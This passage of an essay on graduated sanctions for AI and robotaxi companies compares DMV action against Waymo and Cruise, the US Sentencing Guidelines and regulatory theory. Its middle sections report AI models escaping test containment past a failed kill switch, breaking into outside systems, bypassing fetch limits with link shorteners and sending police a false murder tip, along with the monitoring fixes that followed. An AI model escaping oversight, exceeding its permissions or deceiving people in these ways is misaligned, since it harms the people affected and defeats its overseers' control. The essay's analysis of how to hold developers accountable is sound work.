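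The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. It can act at once in a few situations, including when it finds an "imminent hazard". That means severe injury is substantially likely unless the company stops or limits its operations before an investigation can finish.

A company under an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an official the director appoints, decides the case. The DMV therefore in effect hears appeals against its own orders, whereas British doctors' cases go to an independent tribunal.

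The scheme has no presumptive sanctions. The rules do not specify whether driving into a construction zone should lead to a smaller fleet, a freeway ban or a suspension. Covington also notes that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", although the DMV can revoke a permit on that ground. This leaves the DMV free to choose a restriction that fits the problem, but companies cannot predict the penalty for a breach, and nobody can easily check whether two companies were treated equally.

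### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing on California's freeways. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions and corrective actions, and Waymo paused its freeway rides.

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis. Its recall report described robotaxis entering closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company later resumed freeway service.

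The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it to make it slow down.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman attributed the order to "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. He said these came after the earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The public learned of the order six days later.

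The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable for lifting the ban.

The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and plans to do so. It is back at the first of the three stages on freeways but keeps its full permit on city streets.

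Waymo can build up a record in construction zones while a person is ready to take the wheel, whereas a suspended doctor cannot gather evidence of treating patients safely. The DMV will need to check that Waymo's record includes enough difficult cases, since the last repair also seemed good enough for Waymo to resume service.

Waymo went further than the DMV could require, since the DMV has authority only in California. It stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A car that misreads a closed lane in Burlingame may well do the same in Phoenix.

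### Does a good safety record count?

Waymo says it is working with state officials to return to the freeways. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), a spokesperson stresses that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. The company has also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with its own recall report in June.

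Waymo's best argument is its overall safety record. Its own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, and it claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes. The injury figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If the analysis is right, the freeway ban could lead to more injuries overall, because passengers who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway will mostly travel in cars with human drivers.

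That is a serious objection, but the 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles. Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about a year, with a long pause in the middle, so most of those miles were presumably on city streets. The average is also a poor measure of the risk to road workers, who stand in a closed lane because they expect cars to stay out of it. It was partly luck that a dozen or more incursions injured no one.

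The DMV's choice of sanction also partly answers the objection. Waymo kept its city service, where its record is strongest, and lost access only to the roads where a known fault had come back. Suspending the whole permit would have been much harder to defend.

By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California's rules allow the DMV to immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. If either recall concerns that system, the DMV could take the affected cars off city streets too.

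### Cruise and what it told the regulator

Cruise, a rival robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, lost much more in 2023. That August the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. The rules did not yet mention restrictions, so the DMV needed Cruise's consent.

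On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video.

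On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators but had internet trouble. They never mentioned the dragging aloud, relying on the video to show it. The firm found no proof that they had intended to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

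This account may well be accurate, but it does not excuse Cruise, because one sentence at the meeting would have been enough to disclose what happened. Similarly, a doctor who showed a tribunal a patient's notes without mentioning the most damaging page would get little credit for bringing them.

Other regulators imposed penalties in 2024:

| Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
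| NHTSA | Leaving the dragging out of crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000, with prosecution deferred |

All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for hitting or dragging the woman. Cruise also reportedly paid her a settlement of millions of dollars.

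The suspension mattered more to Cruise than the money, which was a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other executives the next month. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California.

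No regulator barred any of these executives from the industry. Vogt started a robotics company the following year.

Candor may partly explain why Cruise lost both permits while Waymo kept most of its permission. Misrepresentation was one of the DMV's stated grounds for suspending Cruise, and it had no comparable ground against Waymo. But the comparison cannot establish that candor decided the outcomes, because the cases differed in other ways. A Cruise car badly injured someone, while Waymo's freeway incidents injured nobody. The DMV also had fewer options in 2023, because its written rules had no lesser step before suspension.

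### What the DMV weighs and what it leaves out

The DMV gives the most weight to present danger. It bases immediate restrictions on the likelihood of severe injury and can act before anyone is hurt, as the Missouri engineering board could.

The rules do not list earlier violations as an aggravating factor, but repetition clearly counted against Waymo. Groveman treated the November incursions as evidence that the May repair had failed. In lawyer discipline, a repeat offence also suggests that the lawyer deserves a heavier sanction. The DMV's reasoning is narrower and easier to defend because it does not depend on how much blame the company bears.

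The DMV must lift a restriction, a suspension or even a revocation once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the problem. A disbarred American lawyer, by contrast, has to wait at least five years before applying to practice again.

The California DMV's marked-up text shows a worrying change to the rules for lifting a suspension. The old rules required a company to have taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies", whereas the new ones require the DMV to verify that the company has described how it addressed them. The DMV must still be satisfied, and it is asking Waymo for proof, but a less careful official could accept a well-written description.

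A company can lose its permit for giving the DMV incorrect or misleading information, and the DMV can suspend the permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information. But the rules offer no lighter sanction to a company that voluntarily reports a problem. Courts have treated lawyers more gently when they promptly admitted filing fake citations. Similar leniency would be harder to justify for crashes, which companies have to report anyway, but it could encourage them to disclose near misses that no police officer saw.

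The grounds for a sanction do not include intent, apology or inexperience. The hearing may consider only those grounds, so it cannot easily take these factors into account. Leaving out apology seems right, because a sincere apology from Waymo would not make a road worker any safer.

California deals with inexperience before a company gets its permit. A new company has to start with a safety driver, as a new surgeon starts under supervision, and after that it gets no leniency for being new. This protects the public better than giving new companies lighter penalties after a crash.

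Because the DMV's deployment rules do not consider intent, a company that knew its cars were entering construction zones and kept running them would face the same restriction as one that discovered the fault yesterday. Both could return once they had fixed it, and the rules include no fine for the period before the fix. In Cruise's case, the punishment had to come from other authorities, who could impose it only because Cruise had also misled them.

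## Can a company be judged on intent, inexperience, repair and apology?

American courts already score companies on their behaviour. When a federal judge sentences a company for a crime, the Sentencing Guidelines for organisations convert its conduct before and after the offence into a culpability score, which scales the fine. The Guidelines took effect in 1991 and have been advisory since 2005. They cover only crimes, so few of the AI cases in earlier sections would fall under them. But they assign weights to their main factors, unlike the American Bar Association's Standards and Article 99 of the EU's AI Act.

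### The culpability score

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter 8* sets out the steps for fining a company. The judge first finds the base fine, the largest of three sums: a table amount that rises with the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Every company then starts with 5 points, and the judge adds or subtracts from that total.

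| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| A senior person took part in the crime, condoned it or wilfully ignored it | +1 (at least 10 staff) to +5 (at least 5,000) |
| An official finding of similar misconduct in the past ten years | +1 or +2 |
| Breaking a court order | +1 or +2 |
| Obstructing justice | +3 |
| An effective programme for preventing and detecting crime | −3 |
| Self-report, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −5 |
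| Cooperation and acceptance, but no self-report | −2 |
| Acceptance only | −1 |

For scores from 1 to 10, the lowest fine is the base fine multiplied by a fifth of the score, and the highest is twice the lowest. Scores above 10 have the same range as a score of 10. For scores of zero or below, the fine is between 5% and 20% of the base fine.

Suppose a court convicts a company with 300 staff of fraud for selling a diagnostic AI system with faked test results, and the base fine is $10 million. The company's score starts at 5, and because a vice-president knew about the fakery, it rises to 8, which gives a range of $16 million to $32 million. If the company had reported the fraud to the government before any investigation began, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, the score would fall to 3 and the range to between $6 million and $12 million. If it had cooperated and accepted responsibility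 only after investigators arrived, the score would be 6 and the range $12 million to $24 million. Reporting the fraud first therefore accounts for three of the five points deducted.

Law Insider's *Culpability Score*, a collection of clauses from legal agreements, includes the fine calculation for a much bigger case. The company scored 9 because it had at least 1,000 staff and senior people were involved. Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility reduced the score to 7, which gave a range of $291.2 million to $582.4 million on a base fine of $208 million. With the full 5-point reduction, the range would have started at $166.4 million.

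Few companies get that discount in court. In fiscal year 2025, judges applied the fine guideline to 36 of 110 organisations, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. None of the 36 got credit for reporting themselves, 15 got credit for cooperating, and 35 had no compliance programme. Companies that do report themselves may be missing from these figures, because prosecutors often decline to charge them.

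Criminal Legal News' *US Sentencing Commission 2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* reports that the Commission raised the dollar amounts in the guidelines, including those in the organisational fine table, to catch up with inflation since 2015. The smallest base fine rose from $8,500 to $10,000 on 1 November 2026, and the old amounts still apply to earlier offences, according to PolicyRisk's *Sentencing Commission Refines Federal Punishment Rules for Clarity*.

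Of the four factors that recur in professional discipline, the score covers intent (through senior involvement) and something close to apology (through acceptance of responsibility). Repair does not affect the score on its own, because the judge orders restitution separately. Inexperience does not affect it either.

### Intent

Companies often leave better evidence of what they knew than people do. When a lawyer misses a deadline and claims to have forgotten it, a disciplinary panel has to guess whether that is true. A company deciding whether to release an AI model usually produces test reports, risk reviews and emails between people who disagreed. If those records show that engineers warned in March that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in long conversations, and that an executive released it unchanged in April to beat a competitor, a regulator can call that a knowing breach.

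It is harder to say whose knowledge counts as the company's. A developer's tester might know that the company's software for summarising medical notes sometimes omits allergies, while its sales manager knows that a hospital plans to prescribe from the summaries. If neither has told the other, it is unclear whether the company knew that patients were in danger.

Courts have given different answers. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, which would make the developer's breach a knowing one. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Britain's highest court acquitted a supermarket chain over a misleading price offer because the fault lay with a store manager, who was too junior to count as the company. Under that rule, which Parliament has since widened, the developer would not have breached knowingly.

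The Guidelines fall between the two. A company can be guilty because of a junior employee's crime, but its score rises only if senior people took part, condoned the crime or wilfully ignored it, or if tolerance of it was pervasive among people with authority. The official commentary, in Justia's *Determining the Fine* (2005), gives three reasons. Managers' involvement makes a company more to blame, it is a breach of trust in a large and professionally run firm, and larger organisations carry a greater risk of crimes beyond the one before the court. Tolerance by only a few people may count as "pervasive" if they are senior enough.

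The Guidelines' approach seems best for grading AI penalties. If a regulator pooled everything that thousands of employees knew, almost every breach by a large developer would be a knowing one, and intent would no longer separate the worst cases from the rest. Under this approach, executives may arrange not to hear bad news. The rule on wilful ignorance partly deals with this, since it covers an executive who sees warning signs and does not investigate.

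Internal tests raise a more serious objection. Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour and nearly always find some in capable ones. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of several outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the break-ins to an operational failure and two problems with the models' behaviour that the company had already described in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A prosecutor could present those system cards as proof that the company knew about the problems.

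A system card can show that a model sometimes behaves badly in a test, but not that anyone expected it to behave that way towards a real organisation. If every bad result counted as guilty knowledge, developers would have a reason to run fewer tests. A regulator could reasonably treat a result as evidence only of the risk the test measured, then look at what the company did next. A company that skipped an obvious test should not be treated more leniently than one that ran it and got a bad result.

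### Inexperience

The case for leniency is stronger for AI than for law or medicine, because sometimes nobody has the relevant experience. A new surgeon can learn from older ones, but in 2026 no one had spent 20 years supervising AI agents that could browse the web and write code. Young companies also have fewer people to spot a mistake, and some AI laws are so new that nobody knows exactly what they require.

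On the other hand, nobody has to release a system they cannot control. The Texas engineering board similarly punishes work outside an engineer's expertise more heavily than carelessness, because the engineer should have turned the job down.

OpenAI has gone some way towards accepting a similar duty. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs of their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like the ones California requires from driverless car companies. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that the cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. That difficulty is a reason to blame a developer less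 for getting a safety case wrong, but also a reason for the developer to wait before continuing training.

Leniency for inexperience suits deployers better than developers of the most powerful models. A dentist who buys a chatbot to book appointments cannot test it properly, whereas those developers chose to work on technology that nobody fully understands. Levin's test for inexperienced lawyers, which is whether the inexperience caused the misconduct, would work here too. It would help a small clinic that misread unclear instructions, but not a developer that skipped an ordinary security check.

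Inexperience also becomes a weaker excuse as companies publish their mistakes. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, no developer running similar tests could claim that the danger was unheard of. Anthropic started searching its own records two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

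### Repair

A hospital that discovers a common mistake has to retrain its doctors one at a time, and some will forget, whereas a developer can correct every copy of a model with one change. The developer can also run the changed model thousands of times through the situation that caused the harm to see whether the fix works. AI developers can therefore repair more, and faster, than any profession can, which matters if regulators want to reward repair.

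But a fix may be shallow. In a common method of correcting a model, people rate its answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that this may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. When a fix reaches every copy, so does any flaw in it. Waymo's June recall, for example, did not keep its robotaxis out of closed work zones in November. A developer also cannot correct copies that other people have already downloaded.

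Outsiders also struggle to check a fix, and so do the companies themselves. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had given the search to an AI agent to save time, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

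Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. The episode shows how little a regulator could learn from a company's letter saying it has looked into the matter. Anthropic had every record and a strong reason to look carefully, and it still missed an incident until it prepared to show its files to someone else.

Independent checks are the best answer to this objection. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI invited these assessors, so they cannot replace a regulator, but a regulator could use their findings. It could give a company part of the credit for repair immediately and the rest after an outsider has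 tested the fix for several months. British medical tribunals do something similar when they suspend a doctor and review the case later.

### Apology

A company's apology is much weaker evidence of reform than a doctor's. A doctor who apologises is usually the person who caused the harm. A company's apology may come from a chief executive who was not involved and who may leave the following year. Lawyers and publicists may choose its words, and the people who made the mistake may not have seen it.

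According to a theory of crisis communication summarised by Popchanovska and colleagues, companies choose between denying a crisis, playing it down, and rebuilding trust through apology and compensation, depending on how much the public blames them. If so, a regulator can learn more from an apology about the press coverage than about whether the company regrets what it did.

An apology can still do some good, because victims may want to hear one and because it puts facts on the record that the company cannot easily take back. The Guidelines focus on the admission and largely ignore remorse. A company earns the point for accepting responsibility mainly by pleading guilty before trial and truthfully admitting what it did, and the judge may want the chief executive to appear in person at sentencing. American settlements often go further and forbid companies to contradict their admissions in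 public, which a regulator can enforce even though it cannot make the company sincere.

Anthropic's July report shows how hard corporate statements are to classify. The company wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also blamed a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests, and listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. All of that may be accurate, and a disciplinary panel could read it as candour or as a partial excuse. The panel would do better to look at what the company did. Anthropic found the three break-ins by 24 July, wrote to the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

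### How organisations respond to AI incidents

Outright denial seems to be rare in news reports of AI incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article for each, and had a language model list what organisations, courts and others did afterwards. The model found a response in 6,902 of the articles, about 71%. The researchers sorted nearly all of these into 32 types.

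About 1% of the labels (288 of roughly 24,000) were for denial. The label covered only cases where those responsible publicly rejected blame, denied the harm, refused to act, or stayed silent about a harm they knew of. A company that denied responsibility but also fixed the problem received a label for each.

The figure offers little reassurance. News articles report lawsuits, fines and public statements, but they seldom report a quiet engineering fix, and they cannot report an incident that a company has kept hidden. The count includes responses by courts and regulators as well as companies, and the same incident can appear in more than one collection. When the researchers had a second model check a sample, 86.7% of the extracted statements were faithful to the article. Most of the errors came from dropping words that showed doubt or who had made the claim. These errors make repair harder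 to judge, because they can turn "the company said it had fixed the problem" into "the company fixed the problem".

The study cannot show whether companies did what they announced or whether those measures worked, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. It also cannot show whether companies that apologised behaved better later, because none of the 32 types covers apologies.

The researchers do argue, from theory, that denial is harmful in itself because it delays the information that courts and regulators need and so prolongs the danger. In a mild example, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline in effect argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Regulators have better grounds for punishing that kind of denial than for rewarding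 an apology, because denial delays the remedy, while an apology is easy to make. They would have to leave room for companies that honestly dispute the facts, as British courts do for doctors who maintain their innocence.

### Anthropic's false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com and had a form for the public. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site did not describe any suspect.

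Anthropic reported this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had bypassed restrictions. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, and that it had told every agency involved and briefed the White House.

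Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The department still called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Intent is fairly easy to judge here, since nobody at Anthropic wanted to mislead the police. Staff had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). That is negligence in the American Bar Association's sense, because someone had thought about what could go wrong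 on a live website but left out something visitors ordinarily do there.

Inexperience excuses only part of this. Few people would have predicted that a model would invent a murder witness. But web developers have known for decades not to test on live forms, because the submissions reach real recipients.

The repair was substantial. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will reliably catch such behaviour, and it is changing how it trains its models. Switching off access is easy to verify and requires a sacrifice from the company, because tests without the internet are less realistic. The change to training may prove shallow.

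Candour is the hardest factor to assess, because much depends on when Anthropic found the tip. If staff discovered it in late September, telling the police on 7 October was reasonably quick, and the failure was in monitoring. If they had known since July, they kept it from the police for most of the summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic credited its guardrails with preventing the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The false tip was then a month old. Anthropic may not have known about it, but a medical tribunal would probably see such confidence as a lack of insight.

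### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 did less harm but brought a bigger response. A research model was practising web searches on a stored, offline copy of the internet when it found a gap in the filter that handles website addresses and reached the real internet, including a public chatbot service. In its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed.

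OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. The company dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider halt seems to have come some days after the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case the agents had found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another they posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online.

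By Condon's count, it was OpenAI's second halt in three months, which weakens any plea of inexperience. The July escape had already shown that a capable model might find a way out of a closed environment. The difference between the two incidents would be a weak defence. The July models had used a previously unknown software flaw, whereas this was an ordinary gap in a filter, which a security team should find.

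The pause is good evidence of repair, because OpenAI lost time against its rivals and announced no fixed end date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what changed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) also reports. These claims are precise enough that an inspector could check at least one of them, the 35-second cutoff, by timing it.

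OpenAI's record on candour is good but selective. Four days before the escape, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* had introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and published six reports from the previous six months. Because the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI decides what to report. Condon notes that Transluce, an outside evaluator, accused agents that appeared to be OpenAI's of trying to hack a Department of Education website, an accusation OpenAI had not confirmed. OpenAI responded sensibly two months later by inviting Transluce in as an assessor.

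### How three schemes would treat the two incidents

For illustration, the table treats each incident as a careless breach that involved no senior people. No authority has found that either company broke a law in these incidents, and none of the three schemes governs them. The American Bar Association's Standards cover lawyers, Article 99 of the AI Act covers breaches of the Act, and the Guidelines apply only after a criminal conviction.

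| | Bar Association Standards | Article 99 | Sentencing Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's false tip | Reprimand, because potential harm counts | Small fine or none, with credit for telling the authorities | Score of 0 if the report was prompt, 3 if it was late |
| OpenAI's escaped model | Admonition, with the pause as strong mitigation | Small fine or none, with credit for limiting the harm | Score of 0 if OpenAI promptly told the government; no credit for the pause |
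| The earlier incidents in 2026 | Could count as a pattern of misconduct | Not listed, but a regulator may consider them | No effect without an official finding |

In the false-tip case, Article 99 and the Guidelines differ most in how they treat delay. Under Article 99, a regulator could give some credit even for a late report. Under the Guidelines, a company that waits too long loses the self-report discount. Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility would still take off 2 points, leaving a score of 3, but adding a prompt report would have brought the score to zero. On a base fine of $10 million, the delay would raise the minimum fine from $500,000 to $6 million, so the date someone at Anthropic first read the transcript would matter more than any other fact in the case.

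In practice the base fine would be far below $10 million. The tip caused no measurable loss, so a judge might start at $10,000, the bottom of the table, and the fine would then be between $6,000 and $12,000 even with the late report. The Standards suit this kind of incident better, because a panel may count potential harm. If the site had not treated the tip as spam, detectives might have spent days looking for an imaginary witness, or called a grieving family with news of one.

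For OpenAI, the schemes differ most over the pause. It was the most expensive thing the company did, and a panel using the Standards would see a prompt effort, in good faith, to put things right. Under Article 99 it would count as action to limit the effects of the breach. Under the Guidelines it would earn nothing, and OpenAI would score the same if it had fixed the filter overnight and carried on training, provided that it told the government promptly. (A public report might not be enough, since the credit is for telling the authorities.)

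If OpenAI's executives had seen the July escape as a warning and not checked their other training environments, a prosecutor could call that wilful ignorance, which adds 5 points to the score of a company with 5,000 staff. The safety case would help OpenAI here. It rested on a false assumption, but somebody had written that assumption down, which a company that wilfully ignores a risk does not usually do.

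All three schemes would produce mild results, mainly because neither incident hurt anyone much. A British medical tribunal would instead start with the risk of repetition. It would ask whether Anthropic's monitoring now catches a model that is about to submit a form, and whether OpenAI's filters have other gaps. The European Commission has asked both companies similar questions about their earlier incidents. The tribunal's approach is better for systems that run millions of times, because a fault that did no harm in July can do serious harm the next time.

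## Do graduated sanctions prevent repeat harm?

Theorists have argued for decades that a mild first sanction is enough for most people and companies. The evidence is thin, and most of it is about doctors, people on probation and parents, with very little about companies.

### The enforcement pyramid and the commons

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, contains the best-known version of the theory. It pictures a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. As Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) explains, the regulator starts at the bottom by telling a firm what the rule is for and trying to persuade it to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends warning letters or imposes civil penalties. At the top are criminal penalties and the loss of a licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most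 cases should end there.

Persuasion costs regulators little and keeps the goodwill of firms that meant to obey. It works on other firms mainly because they know the regulator can go further. Companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure will hardly ever use it, so a threat to move up one step is more believable. Braithwaite, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), also argues that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire. If a regulator can't tell beforehand which will work on a particular firm, it makes sense to try the cheaper one first, as long as a failed attempt does little damage.

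The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compared shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. Graduated sanctions were one of eight features that the lasting systems tended to share. In some Japanese villages, someone caught breaking the rules of the common forest might owe the guard some sake, while a persistent offender could lose access altogether. Ostrom thought a small penalty was enough to remind people who had slipped in a bad year to follow the rules, and that it reassured everyone else that cheats got caught.

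Ostrom's findings about village commons may not carry over to AI. Villagers watch one another daily, expect to be neighbours for decades, and lose little when one person takes too much firewood. Outsiders, by contrast, can seldom see what an AI developer is doing, and one breach can affect millions of people. Ostrom's comparison also can't establish that graduated sanctions kept the commons going, since villagers who already trusted each other may have found mild penalties easier to adopt.

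### Working out the expected penalty

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker suggested that a person who cares only about costs and benefits will break a rule if the gain is greater than the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. A company with a 10% chance of paying a €10 million fine faces an expected penalty of €1 million, so the fine won't stop it from breaking the rule if it can make €2 million by doing so.

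Suppose the regulator now offers a 50% discount for self-reporting. If every fined company gets the discount, the fine falls to €5 million, and the chance of detection must double to 20% to keep the expected penalty at €1 million. That could happen if self-reports free inspectors to look for companies that stay silent, or reveal breaches that nobody would otherwise have found.

The discount also has to persuade companies to report, and 50% may not be enough. A company that reports is certain to pay €5 million, while one that stays silent pays €10 million only if someone catches it.

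| Chance of being caught | Expected fine if the company stays silent | Fine if it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1 million | €5 million |
| 20% | €2 million | €5 million |
| 50% | €5 million | €5 million |
| 80% | €8 million | €5 million |

Reporting pays only if the company thinks it is more likely than not to be caught. If the chance of detection were 10%, the discount for reporting would have to be more than 90% to make it worthwhile. The American Sentencing Guidelines have the same problem. In the earlier example of the company that faked its test results, the lowest possible fine was $6 million if it reported the fraud itself and $12 million if it cooperated only after investigators arrived. Considering only the fine, the company would do better financially to keep quiet unless it expected a better than even chance of discovery.

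Real companies may also report a breach because staff might talk to a journalist first or because executives think reporting is right. But in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on environmental enforcement, Heyes (1998) notes that regulators lack information, penalties are limited in size, and firms try to evade detection. A very large fine can therefore give a company more reason both to avoid a breach and to hide one.

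Becker's reasoning suggests that graduated sanctions are a mistake, at least for first offences, because a company that expects only a warning loses nothing by breaking the rule once. The best reply is that many first breaches are accidents, and a company that doesn't know it is breaking a rule isn't weighing the penalty. Warnings also take less work than court cases, so a regulator can respond to far more breaches. Neither point helps with a company that breaks the rule on purpose, and this matters because Texas gives its 60-day cure period to companies accused of deliberate harm.

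### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied parents who came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks they only counted the late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then began to charge 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. After 12 weeks those centres dropped the fine without explanation. These are the average numbers of late collections per centre per week:

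| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents who were often late might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine suggested that nothing worse would follow. Parents tested this over several weeks and found it was true, and removing the fine did not restore their uncertainty. The fine was also a reasonable price, since a babysitter at the time would have charged up to 10 shekels for half an hour.

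The experiment is evidence against small fixed fines, but not necessarily against graduated sanctions. The centres charged the same fine however often a parent was late. Parents might have behaved differently if a third late collection had put their child's place at risk, and Gneezy and Rustichini suppose that a very large fine would have worked.

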